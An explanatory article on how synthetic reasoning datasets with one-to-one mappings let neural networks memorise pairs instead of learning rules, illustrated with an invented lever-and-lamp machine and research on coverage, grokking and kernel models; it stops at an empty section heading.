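# Memorised pairs or learned rules: one-to-one mappings in synthetic reasoning datasets

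## What is a one-to-one mapping, and how does a memorised pair differ from a learned rule?

A synthetic reasoning dataset is a collection of problems written by a computer program, called a generator. The generator draws the parts of each problem at random, works out the answer from a known rule, and renders the result as text, symbols or a picture. Researchers use such data to train neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, and to measure how well those networks reason. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), generators usually use strict templates, formal grammars and logic programs, which an ordinary computer can run at any scale for free. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a public library of more than 100 generators, for subjects from algebra to games.

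Besides supplying many problems, a synthetic dataset lets a program mark every answer, because the designer knows the rule. The designer also decides which problems the model learns from (the training set) and which it is tested on (the test set). With text from the internet, nobody can be sure what a model has already seen. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided that problem by training models from scratch on strings of letters that their own program generated.

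In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited their own 50 generators and several other collections, and found subtle mismatches between the problems, the expected answers and the scoring. Another fault is harder to spot because every answer in the data is correct. A million different examples may contain only a handful of pairings between part of a problem and its answer, and a model can memorise those pairings. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that a generator removes worries about memorisation because no two of its examples are identical, but this only protects against memorising whole examples.

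### Seven levers, seven settings, seven lamps

A small invented dataset makes the fault visible. A machine has seven levers, numbered 0 to 6, a dial with seven settings, also 0 to 6, and seven lamps with the same numbers. Pulling a lever lights one lamp, according to the rule

lamp = (lever + setting) mod 7,

where "mod 7" means the remainder after division by 7. Lever 3 with the dial at 5 makes 8, the remainder is 1, and lamp 1 comes on. The lever is the cause, the lamp is the effect, and the combination of a lever with a setting is a pairing. There are 49 pairings. The arithmetic is the same as in one of the operations that Zhao and colleagues used, which moves each letter a fixed number of places round the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR after a shift of 13. Their version divides by 26.

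| Lever | Dial 0 | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 | Dial 4 | Dial 5 | Dial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | **6** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5** |

Now suppose the programmer mistakenly has the generator draw one random number and use it for both the lever and the dial. The setting then always equals the lever number, and only the seven pairings in bold reach the training set. Lever 0 lights lamp 0, lever 1 lights lamp 2, lever 2 lights lamp 4, and so on. Each lever lights exactly one lamp, and no two levers share a lamp, so the data form a one-to-one mapping. The generator can still produce any number of examples with new names, wording and pictures, and they all obey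 the rule.

A model can reach a perfect training score on these data in several ways. It can store seven links from lever to lamp and ignore the dial (one-part lookup), because the lever alone determines the lamp in these data. It can store all seven pairings of lever and dial with their lamps (whole-pair lookup). Or it can learn the rule, which is to add the two numbers and take the remainder. These methods give different results only on pairings missing from training, such as lever 3 with the dial at 5. One-part lookup gives lamp 6, whole-pair lookup has no entry, and the rule gives lamp 1.

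The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus illustrates the distinction in *Relations between Variables* (2003) with a table in which entry 1 is Adam, 2 is Eve, 3 is Cain and 4 is Abel. He argues that reading off an entry applies no rule, because a rule is open-ended and covers every member of a class, familiar or not. In a world as small as the lever machine, the distinction can be invisible. A model that has stored all 49 pairings answers every question about the machine correctly, and only a change to the machine would reveal that it relies on a stored table.

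### One-to-one mappings that are rules

In a one-to-one mapping, each output comes from a single input. Such a mapping is not a problem in itself. Copying the input is one example, and is about as simple as a rule can be. Doubling a number is another. Labelling numbers as odd or even is not one-to-one, since many inputs share each label. Marcus singles out one-to-one mappings as the best evidence for rule learning, because every new input requires a new output, so memorising old outputs doesn't help.

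Whether a learner has found the rule depends on which examples it met. Marcus gives four training items that each map to themselves: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. He then asks what 1111 should produce. Nearly everyone answers 1111, but all four training items end in 0, so the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits them equally well and gives 1110.

Neural networks trained on the same example can learn a rule or memorise the output. *Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) trained image networks to reproduce their input, giving each a single training image, a handwritten 7. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters, copied new images fairly accurately if they had up to five layers, but those with twenty layers produced the 7 whatever image they received. Both groups had fitted the training example, and the training objective didn't favour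 copying over repeating the 7.

At the other extreme, one-to-one data can have no rule. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) uses random strings of eight characters, each paired with one random partner. A learner can only memorise these pairs, and cannot work out the partner of a string it has not seen. The lever data do have a rule, but the seven bold cells fit a memorised table equally well. The problem is in the sample, and a generator that used the same rule but let the dial turn freely would avoid it.

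### Fixed partners with the answer elsewhere

Designers can easily confuse the lever fault with another, in which two inputs always occur together but the answer depends on something else. Suppose the generator draws two levers side by side and asks which is higher. Lever 0 appears only beside lever 1, lever 2 only beside lever 3, and lever 4 only beside lever 5, but the program sets the heights at random. Knowing which levers are in the picture doesn't help predict the answer, and a model that ignored their heights would be right about half the time.

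So the model has to look at the picture, and it cannot pass by storing an answer for each lever. It may still learn a separate comparison for each familiar pair of levers, and then fail when lever 0 stands beside lever 3. Experimenters have tested for this with pairs of letters. The two faults need different checks. A second model trained on the lever number alone would score perfectly on the original dataset, which would expose its fault. The same check would not reveal the fault in the pictures, so there the designer has to count how many different partners each lever has.

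### Stimulus and response

Psychologists studied the lever fault long before anyone trained a neural network on it, and their term for the stored link, a stimulus-response association, is still used. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, held that repetition, and satisfaction after an act, strengthen the bond between the situation and the response. Psychologists no longer treat such bonds as a full account of learning. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, still finds the idea useful for habits, but points out that rats trained to press a lever for food press less once experimenters have made the food repellent to them, which a bare link between situation and act would not predict. Psychologists also developed the method for telling such links from a concept. In a matching task, a pigeon sees a sample shape and must peck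 whichever of two other shapes is the same. According to Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, the bird can memorise each whole display, learn "if circle, peck circle" for each shape, or learn to pick the match. These correspond closely to whole-pair lookup, one-part lookup and the rule. All three earn the same reward in training, so experimenters test whether the skill transfers to new stimuli, such as colours instead of shapes. In one study they describe, pigeons trained with two stimuli, which make four displays, failed this test, while pigeons trained with three stimuli, which make twelve displays, passed it at a very high level, perhaps because twelve displays are harder to memorise.

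In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the name "shortcut learning" to the general pattern in which an artificial neural network adopts a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

### Four tests

The designer of a synthetic dataset can do what the pigeon researchers did, with finer control. Four tests matter for the lever machine. The last column shows how a model that has stored one lamp per lever would answer.

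| Test | Example | Correct lamp | Lamp from the stored link |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rendering of an old pairing | Lever 3, dial at 3, in new words | 6 | 6 |
| Held-out pairing | Lever 3, dial at 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Changed rule | Lever 3, dial at 3, on a machine that adds an extra 1 | 0 | 6 |
| New cause | Lever 9, dial at 3 | 5 | none |

**New renderings** result when a designer generates a large file and sets aside a random tenth of it for testing. This test is in-distribution, meaning that its examples come from the same source as the training data. The wording is new but the pairings are the same, so a model that has only memorised the pairs can pass. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) show that passing such a test can be weak evidence of a learned rule. Their networks read a short sequence with the pattern ABA or ABB and completed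 a second one in the same pattern. In the most biased version of the training data, half of the symbols occurred only in the A role and half only in the B role, so a symbol's identity revealed its role. Accuracy on new examples of the same type stayed near the maximum. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained on only 100 symbols failed, but networks trained on larger vocabularies passed.

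The reversal is a **held-out pairing**, a combination of familiar parts that the designer kept out of training. The definition in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) requires that training and test share no type of combination, and that every part and rule in the test also occur in training. For example, a model trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" might be tested on "jump twice and turn left". Zhao and colleagues ran a test of this kind with two operations on letter strings, the alphabet shift and a rotation of the letters' positions. They trained models on three of the four possible two-step sequences and tested them on the fourth. Exact accuracy was 100% on the familiar sequences and 0.01% on the new one, where the models wrote correct intermediate steps and then a wrong final answer. Three sequences are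 very few, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on thousands.

Combinations can also be new to different degrees. *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) uses Sudoku-like puzzles, each with two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. It distinguishes new sets of rules, in which every pair may have appeared together in training puzzles, from pairs of rules that never appeared together in training. A designer who reports only "unseen combinations" may have tested the first kind, which is much easier.

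A **changed-rule** test keeps the old levers and settings but changes which lamps are correct. Sommers, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Sparks of cognitive flexibility*, trained a network to decide whether pictures of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule, such as having a floor of a certain colour. The rule switched after every 800 pictures, so the right response to the same picture could change from yes to no. The test is fair only if the model can find out the new rule. Otherwise, a model that had learned the old rule perfectly would fail as badly as a lookup table. Sommers and colleagues provided this evidence through error signals. A language model can get it from an episode, a self-contained problem that opens with a few demonstrations of the machine as it now works. The form of the evidence matters too. Gangloff and Hůla conveyed the rules through either a symbolic description or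 two solved puzzles. On new combinations of familiar rules, the description did slightly better, 99% against 95%. On unfamiliar rules whose components had never occurred together in training, the description did worse than no information, while the solved puzzles still helped.

**New causes** distinguish a table from a rule most clearly, because the table has no entry for them. Marcus and his colleagues tested seven-month-old infants in this way. The infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, and attended longer to those that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to those that kept it.

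Failure on new items is harder to interpret than success. If a lever is known only as "the brass one", with no number such as 9 to use in the sum, no learner could work out which lamp it lights. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* warns that pigeons tend to avoid anything unfamiliar, so their accuracy can drop simply because an item is new. A network has a similar problem with a symbol that did not occur in training, because training never adjusted its internal representation of that symbol. Success can also mislead if the new items resemble the old ones. Some pigeons trained on red and green did reasonably well with yellow and blue, which Colombo and Scarf attributed to the birds' tendency to treat yellow like red and blue like green.

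## What do the training pairs tell a learner, and what do they leave open?

A stored table and the correct rule both fit all seven pairings that the faulty generator produces. "Double the lever" and "double the setting" fit them too, because the setting always equals the lever number. On the held-out pairing of lever 3 with the dial at 5, the correct lamp is 1, but doubling the lever gives lamp 6 and doubling the setting gives lamp 3.

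### How many answers fit

Many more formulas fit the seven examples. Take any whole number c from 0 to 6 and compute

lamp = (c × lever + (2 − c) × setting) mod 7.

When the setting equals the lever, the two terms add up to twice the lever, so all seven versions fit the training data. The correct rule is c = 1, doubling the lever is c = 2, and doubling the setting is c = 0. No two versions agree on a held-out pairing. Their answers differ by a multiple of (lever − setting), and because 7 is prime, that difference never leaves a remainder of 0. For lever 3 and setting 5, the seven versions give lamps 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, 0 and 5. So for any lamp proposed for that pairing, a short formula gives that lamp and also fits every training example.

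A complete description of the machine assigns one of seven lamps to each of 49 pairings. The training data fix seven of these entries and leave 42 free. Without the restriction to short formulas, 7⁴² tables, or about 3 × 10³⁵, fit the data, and only one of them describes the machine.

Statisticians call this situation the Rashomon effect, a name that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits to Breiman (2001). The paper looks for the easiest intervention on which two candidate models disagree. For the seven formulas, one extra example with the dial set to a number other than the lever's own is enough to rule out all but the correct formula, but the same example leaves 7⁴¹ tables. How much a learner can conclude from a new example therefore depends on which candidates it was already considering, and the examples don't determine that.

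### Worse than guessing

A learner that has stored one lamp for each lever does worse on the held-out pairings than one that guesses. For lever 3, it has stored lamp 6. Each lamp occurs exactly once in the row for lever 3, and lamp 6 occurs at dial 3, the training pairing, so lamp 6 is wrong at the other six settings. The same holds for every lever, so the stored answers are wrong on all 42 held-out pairings, while guessing, with a 1 in 7 chance of being right, would get about six right.

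A Latin square is a table in which every symbol occurs once in each row and each column. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built Latin squares with 97 rows from random matchings, so that the entries followed no arithmetic rule, and trained 24 networks on some of the cells. The networks fitted the training cells but scored below 0.14% on the rest, where guessing would score about 1%. Scoring so far below chance suggests that the networks were reusing answers from training cells in the same row or column, which can never be right in a Latin square.

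A learner that fails on the 42 pairings may still have learned a rule, such as "double the lever", rather than stored a table. This rule is short and, unlike the table, applies to new levers. For lever 9 it gives lamp 4, which is correct only if the dial stands at 2. If a tester added new levers but still tied the dial to the lever, by setting it to the lever's remainder after division by 7, a learner following this rule would score perfectly without ever using the dial.

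*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses addition mod 7 to contrast a predictor that memorises with one that uses the rule. Both fit three training examples perfectly. One-to-one data also permit a third outcome, a wrong rule that extends smoothly to new cases. Which fitting solution a network learns depends on the network and its training, and cannot be inferred from the number of solutions.

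### How much the lever gives away

Conditional entropy measures how far the lever alone determines the lamp. It is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the lamp once the lever is known, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In symbols,

H(lamp | lever) = − Σ p(lever) Σ p(lamp | lever) log₂ p(lamp | lever),

where the first sum runs over the levers and the second over the lamps. In the faulty data each lever has one lamp, so the entropy is 0 bits. Someone who did not know the lever would face seven equally likely lamps, which is log₂ 7 or about 2.81 bits. The lever therefore gives away everything.

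The designer can repair the generator step by step by increasing k, the number of settings that appear with each lever. These settings are the lever's own number and the next k − 1 numbers, wrapping from 6 to 0, and all appear equally often. Each lever then lights k different lamps equally often, so the entropy of the lamp given the lever is log₂ k bits. A learner using only the lever can be right in at most 1/k of the examples, by always naming one of that lever's k lamps. The training set contains 7k of the 49 pairings, and the other 7(7 − k) are held out.

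| Settings per lever (k) | Training pairings | Entropy of lamp given lever (bits) | Best lever-only training accuracy | Held-out pairings | Complete tables that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 100% | 42 | 7⁴² |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 50% | 35 | 7³⁵ |
| 3 | 21 | 1.58 | 33% | 28 | 7²⁸ |
| 4 | 28 | 2 | 25% | 21 | 7²¹ |
| 5 | 35 | 2.32 | 20% | 14 | 7¹⁴ |
| 6 | 42 | 2.58 | 17% | 7 | 7⁷ |
| 7 | 49 | 2.81 | 14% | 0 | 1 |

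With a second setting for each lever, one-part lookup already fails in training, because a learner that ignores the dial gets half the examples wrong. The same count applies to a learner that looks only at the dial, because each setting also occurs with k levers. The second setting also rules out every wrong formula in the family above. When the setting is one step ahead of the lever, the formula gives twice the lever plus (2 − c), while the true lamp is twice the lever plus 1, so c must be 1.

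The training data don't rule out whole-pair lookup at any value of k. A table with 7k rows, one for each training pairing of lever and setting, fits the data perfectly but gives no answers for held-out pairings. Even at k = 6, more than 800,000 ways of completing the table fit the training data. A training score can therefore show that a learner uses both parts of the input, but not that it adds them.

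The figures for entropy and accuracy assume that the k settings are equally common. If each lever appears with two settings but one makes up 90% of its examples, the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47, and the lever alone gives 90% accuracy. Counting partners would put this dataset in the second row of the table, but the shortcut helps a learner almost as much as it would in the first row.

### A million copies

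None of the numbers in the table depends on the length of the file. If the generator writes out each of the seven pairings a million times, the proportions, the entropy of 0 bits and the count of fitting tables all stay the same. The first copy of "lever 3, dial 3, lamp 6" eliminates every table with another lamp in that cell, and later copies eliminate no others. Repeats would help if the generator sometimes recorded the wrong lamp, because a learner could then average out the errors, but the generator makes none.

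Rewording the examples doesn't help much more. Describing lever 3 in a hundred different ways can usefully teach a model that the wording is irrelevant, but it doesn't show which lamp lights when the dial stands at 5. Longer training can change which of the solutions that fit the training pairs a network ends up with, but it adds no information about the machine.

In ordinary experiments on modular addition, by contrast, each number is paired with many others. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes a typical one, in which two numbers from 0 to 96 are added mod 97. The experimenters draw 1,882 of the 9,409 possible pairs at random for training, so each first number appears with about 19 different second numbers. With the lever fault, a dataset built from the same numbers would contain only 97 distinct pairs, about 1% of the total, however long the file was.

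### Interchangeable parts

Noticing that two parts of the input are interchangeable is an ability between storing pairings and knowing the rule. If two levers have always lit the same lamp as each other, a learner can apply what it knows about one to the other without any arithmetic. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into an exact boundary, which they called the coverage principle and defined in four steps.

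1. Two fragments of input **co-occur** when the data contain both of them in the same surroundings, meaning that the rest of the input is identical. Two levers co-occur at dial 3 if the data show each of them with the dial at 3.
2. Two fragments are **functionally equivalent** if they co-occur at least t times and the output is the same every time. A single disagreement disqualifies them.
3. The **substitution graph** has a point for every possible input, seen or unseen. A line joins two inputs if they differ only by a swap of functionally equivalent fragments.
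4. The **coverage** of a dataset is every input that a path in this graph connects to some training example.

Chang and colleagues write the threshold t as k and call the result k-coverage. It depends only on the data, so the program they released can compute it before anyone trains a model. The program records the output each fragment gave in each context and compares the records. A repeated example overwrites its own record, so duplicates don't change the coverage.

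In the faulty lever data, no two levers share a setting, so no two levers co-occur. No two settings share a lever either. The graph therefore has no lines, and the coverage consists of the seven training pairings.

Coverage can grow if the machine has levers that do the same thing. Suppose it also has levers 7 to 13, which brings the number of pairings to 98. Because of the remainder, lever 7 behaves exactly like lever 0, lever 8 like lever 1, and so on, so each original lever has a twin. Suppose the training data show each original lever at k dial settings, as before, and each twin only once, with the dial set to the number of its original lever. Levers 3 and 10 both light lamp 6 at dial 3, so with a threshold of one they are functionally equivalent. If the data also show that lever 3 lights lamp 1 at dial 5, a learner can infer that lever 10 does too.

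| Settings shown for each original lever | Training pairings | Pairings in the coverage, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 21 | 28 |
| 4 | 35 | 56 |
| 7 | 56 | 98 |

In the first row, the twins are equivalent but coverage does not increase, because lever 3 has appeared only at settings where lever 10 has also appeared. In the last row, 56 examples cover the whole machine. The learner never needs to know that the machine performs addition. If the threshold were two shared settings, these gains would all disappear, because each twin has appeared only once.

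### Why addition never gains coverage

Without the twins, more variety in the training set does not extend coverage beyond the pairings it contains. Two different levers from 0 to 6 never light the same lamp at the same setting, so every setting they share is evidence that they are not interchangeable. Even if the designer puts 48 of the 49 pairings into the training set, it covers only those 48. The same is true of every Latin square.

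Yet networks do learn modular addition from part of the table. Gu and colleagues trained 30 networks on addition mod 97 after shuffling the names of the inputs and outputs, and the median accuracy on held-out cells was 100%. Coverage therefore limits what a learner can do by substitution, but not what networks can learn in general. The other route is to use a property of the whole operation, such as commutativity, which means that lever 3 with the dial at 5 lights the same lamp as lever 5 with the dial at 3. Chang and colleagues call this property-based generalisation.

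Hyeonbin Hwang, one of their co-authors, followed this up with Park in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026). Hwang and Park measured how far a network's predictions for x + y and y + x disagreed during training, and did the same for associativity, the law that (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z). Runs whose disagreement fell below a characteristic level went on to perfect test accuracy and the others did not, although the threshold was slightly blurred. Adding a penalty for breaking these laws made networks reach perfect accuracy sooner, by a factor of up to a hundred in one setting. This speedup is good evidence that the laws matter, but the penalty also supplies information missing from the examples, namely that the operation obeys these laws.

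One-to-one lever data give this route almost no support. Swapping lever and setting in "lever 3, dial 3" gives "lever 3, dial 3" again, so no training example has a different, swapped version to compare it with. Each instance of associativity involves four additions, and 0 + 0 + 0 is the only instance for which all four are in the training set.

Even a learner that assumed both laws, and also that each lamp occurs once in every row, could not identify the true table from the seven examples, because three complete tables fit them. The two wrong tables come from the true one by renaming 3, 6 and 5 in a circle, in one direction or the other, for levers, settings and lamps alike. Doubling also takes 3 to 6, 6 to 5 and 5 back to 3, so the renaming leaves the set of training examples unchanged. For lever 1 with the dial at 3, the three tables give lamps 4, 5 and 0.

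When pairings are drawn at random instead of one per lever, how much a learner can infer from some of the cells depends on the table's structure. Gu and colleagues considered every network that fits the observed cells with the smallest possible weights, and asked whether all, some or none of them get the other cells right. They proved that for addition, and for the table of any finite commutative group, all of them do as the table grows, given any fixed share of the cells. In their experiments, the share needed for addition fell from 33% of a table with 47 rows to 20% of one with 211 rows.

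They proved the opposite for a Latin square picked at random from all that exist. The chance that any learner reaches any fixed accuracy on the hidden cells shrinks to zero as the table grows. The proof works by counting. If a table has q rows and a learner sees a share α of its q² cells, it can meet at most q^(αq²) different sets of answers, and so can produce at most that many predictions. There are at least (q/e²)^(q²) Latin squares, where e is about 2.718. For large q the squares vastly outnumber the predictions, even if each prediction counts as a success for every square fairly close to it. The bound only has an effect above 14 rows, so it doesn't apply to a machine with seven levers, but it explains why a better learner can't make up for a lack of structure in the task.

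### Random functions and GPT-2

Chang and colleagues designed their data so that substitution was the only way to solve the task, to see what networks would do. Their basic task takes three symbols from a set of 50. A first function turns the first two symbols into a hidden intermediate symbol, and a second function turns that and the third symbol into the answer. Both functions are random tables, so commutativity and other regularities can't help. The researchers set aside 70% of the entries in each table for training and built training examples only from combinations of those entries. They then trained GPT-2, a language-model design from 2019, from scratch.

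The experimenters tested GPT-2 on two kinds of new example. In the first, both table entries had appeared in training, but never together. In the second, at least one entry had never appeared in training. Accuracy on the second kind stayed at about 1 in 50, the chance level, throughout training, up to 50,000 passes through the data. This result is more a check on the design than a finding about GPT-2. Nobody can deduce an entry of a random table from the other entries, so any score above chance would have meant that the data leaked the answer.

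With 5,000 training examples, the coverage at a threshold of one included every test item of the first kind, so a learner that trusted a single shared context would have got them all right, but GPT-2 did not. In a run with 10,000 examples, the model answered items with more shared contexts correctly much sooner, and items with little support lagged behind even after very long training. One shared context is weak evidence here, since two unrelated fragments agree by chance about once in 50 times. Inside the network, fragments that stood for the same hidden symbol formed clusters, which were tighter where the data gave more evidence of equivalence and did not form for items outside the coverage.

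The number of examples needed for near-perfect accuracy grew steeply with the number of symbols, n, because about n pairs of opening symbols lead to each hidden symbol and the learner has to link all of them through shared third symbols. With N training examples, two such pairs share about N²/n⁵ third symbols on average. A random graph of n points becomes connected once the chance of a link between two points exceeds roughly 1/n. If a link takes t shared third symbols, that happens when N reaches about n to the power 2.5 − 0.5/t, ignoring slowly growing factors. The exponent is 2 if one shared symbol is enough, 2.25 if two are needed, and approaches 2.5 as t increases.

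The measured exponents for GPT-2 were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At 2.26, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by almost five. The largest model had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its exponent was no lower. The effect of size is a little less clear in another of Chang and colleagues' tasks, in which two separate functions feed a third, because the exponent fell from 2.47 to 2.17 as the model grew. They located each data requirement only to within about 25%, which could shift an exponent by about 0.2 over the range from 50 to 200 symbols.

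When the model had to write out the hidden symbol before the answer, the exponent for a three-step task dropped from 2.58 to 1.76, because each step became a separate, simpler problem. When the second opening symbol affected the answer both directly and through the hidden symbol, accuracy stayed well short of perfect after normal training, even when the training set contained most of the possible combinations. In this task, two fragments with the same hidden symbol are interchangeable only if they also share that second symbol, so the data contain far fewer equivalences. Writing out the hidden symbol helped but did not fully solve the problem.

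In the 2025 text, coverage was a principle that bounded any learner relying mainly on pattern matching, whereas the final ICLR version, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), defines pattern matching as generalisation inside the coverage. The boundary therefore holds by definition, and a network that succeeds outside it has used another mechanism. The link between the amount of shared context and accuracy can still be refuted, as can the predicted growth in the data required. The final version makes a stronger claim about that growth. The earlier derivation gave only a lower bound and treated the links in the graph as independent, whereas the later one proves that the same exponent is also sufficient, and necessary for thresholds of two or more. The final version also adds a test on Mamba, a different type of network, with a measured exponent of 2.00. It drops modular arithmetic from its examples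 of property-based generalisation but keeps commutativity, so the argument about the levers is unaffected.

### New combinations that are not new

A test pairing can be absent from training and still be one that a learner can work out by substitution, like lever 10 at dial 5 in the machine with twins. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem when the parts being combined are operations applied in sequence instead of symbols.

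Pruthi and colleagues made six operations, each a random one-to-one table that replaces every letter with another, then trained small networks on some sequences of operations and tested them on others. Networks trained only on final outputs scored exactly 0% on the unseen sequences, at every length from two to six. When the researchers padded the sequences with an operation that does nothing, the same kind of network became nearly perfect. Padding had created sequences that look different but compute the same thing, such as "nothing, A, B" and "A, nothing, B", and random splitting had put one in training and the other in the test. Networks trained to write out every intermediate result did well in both cases.

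Pruthi and colleagues controlled the overlap directly with a second set of operations, such as sorting a string or extracting its vowels. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did. Finding this gap required a strict split, in which two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same output on as few as 1% of random inputs. When the threshold was 95% instead, accuracy was 84% on the split meant to have no overlap, because sequences that gave the same output on fewer than 95% of inputs were still on both sides of it.

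## Why does a network store the pairs when a rule would fit as well?

The seven training pairings fit a stored table, a wrong formula and the correct rule equally well, so which one a network learns depends on how it is trained and built. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked this out for kernel models, which are simple enough for exact proofs. A kernel model describes each input by a fixed set of features and learns only a weight for each feature. Very wide neural networks behave almost like kernel models when training barely changes their internal features.

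### Sums of parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. Lever 3 is then no closer to lever 4 than to lever 0, so a model cannot get the answer from resemblance between levers. Under this assumption they proved that a kernel model's output is always a sum, with one value for each part of the input and one for each combination of parts that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. For the lever machine,

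output = value(lever) + value(setting) + value(this lever with this setting),

and the last term exists only for training pairings. That term lets the model fit any training set, even one with random answers. On a held-out pairing it disappears, and the output is the lever's value plus the setting's value.

This rules out many tasks. For example, the faulty data leave out the four pairings of levers 0 and 3 with dial settings 1 and 5. If each output is a sum of two values, one for the lever and one for the dial, the outputs for (0, 1) and (3, 5) must add up to the same total as the outputs for (0, 5) and (3, 1). But the correct lamps for the first two pairings are 1 and 1, which total 2, and those for the other two are 5 and 4, which total 9. A kernel model that gives the lamp as a single number must therefore get at least one of the four wrong, whatever other pairings it trained on. Networks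 that learn modular addition from part of the table need something that kernel models lack, most likely features that change during training.

Kernel models also can't infer that A belongs with C after learning that A belongs with B and B with C. They can infer that A ranks above C after learning that A ranks above B and B above C, because giving each item a value is enough to encode a ranking.

### Splitting the credit

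A network may be unable to recover a rule from one-to-one data, even when the rule is a plain sum. Suppose A = 1, B = 6, S = 4 and T = 3. The training set contains two examples, (A, S) = 5 and (B, T) = 9, and the learner is given the totals but not the values of the individual letters.

The model has one weight for each of the four parts, all starting at 0. Gradient descent trains it by repeatedly changing each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A and S always appear together, so every step changes their weights by the same amount. They end at 2.5 each, and B and T end at 4.5 each. Of all the weights that fit the data, these have the smallest sum of squares, so they are called the minimum-norm solution. If the model also has a weight for each whole pair, again starting at 0, three weights share each total. A, S and the pair (A, S) then get 1.67 each, and B, T and their pair get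 3 each.

| Pairing | True value | Weights for parts only | Weights for parts and whole pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, S), trained | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (B, T), trained | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| (A, T), held out | 4 | 7 | 4.67 |
| (B, S), held out | 10 | 7 | 4.67 |

The first model correctly predicts that the two held-out values total 14, because any additive rule that fits the training data must give that total. However, the data don't determine how to divide that total between them. The second model assigns part of the credit to whole pairs that never occur again, so both predictions fall by a third. The result for (A, T) is close to the true value only by luck.

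One more example, (A, T) = 4, determines the first model's value for (B, S), which must be 5 + 9 − 4 = 10, and gradient descent finds it. The second model also fits all three examples but predicts about 4.86 for (B, S), because much of each total can still come from the pair itself.

The same sharing happens with the levers. A model with one score per lamp chooses the lamp with the highest score. In the faulty data, lever 3 always comes with lamp 6, and dial 5 always comes with lamp 3. For lever 3 with the dial at 5, lamps 6 and 3 therefore tie, and the correct lamp, 1, scores zero. If the model's features respond more strongly to the lever than to the dial, the lever gets more of the credit and the model chooses lamp 6, which is one-part lookup.

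### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

Lippl and Stachenfeld found that kernel models give weight to whole pairs even when the training data identify the rule. They trained the models to add two items with hidden values from −4 to 4, using only pairs in which at least one item was worth 0. These data are not one-to-one, because the zero item appears with every other item. In one example, the model fitted the training pairs perfectly, but its answers to the other pairs were two thirds of the true sums. They call this distortion a memorisation leak.

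They derived its size for a whole family of such tasks. Let s be the share of the model's features that responds to each single part, which leaves 1 − 2s for whole pairs. Let p be the number of items that the training set shows with every partner. If the hidden values average zero, both over all items and over these p, the model's answer to a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

m = p·s / (1 + (p − 2)·s).

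The formula follows because a part's weight gets credit from all p of its training pairings, while the weight for a whole pair gets credit from only one.

| Share for each part (s) | Share for whole pairs | m when p = 1 | m when p = 3 | m when p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Adding partners reduces the leak, but some remains as long as any features respond to whole pairs. Adding layers can make it worse. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that in a random network with ReLU units, a common type, the share for the full combination approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, and in that limit the network works as a lookup table.

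They also identified a shortcut bias, in which a model relies on a part that predicts the answer in most training examples. Their test has a context and two features. The first feature determines whether the answer is category 1 or 2 in context 1, and the second feature does so in context 2. A model can solve this task by adding up a value for each pairing of a context with a feature, because every such pairing occurs in training. In the hardest version, the training data leave out every case where the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. Of the remaining cases, two thirds of those in context 1 belong to category 1, and two thirds of those in context 2 belong to category 2. A model can therefore guess the category from the context and memorise the exceptions, but that guess is always wrong on the cases left out. The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on these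 cases, depending on how strongly their features responded to single parts, pairs and the full combination.

### How well real networks fit the theory

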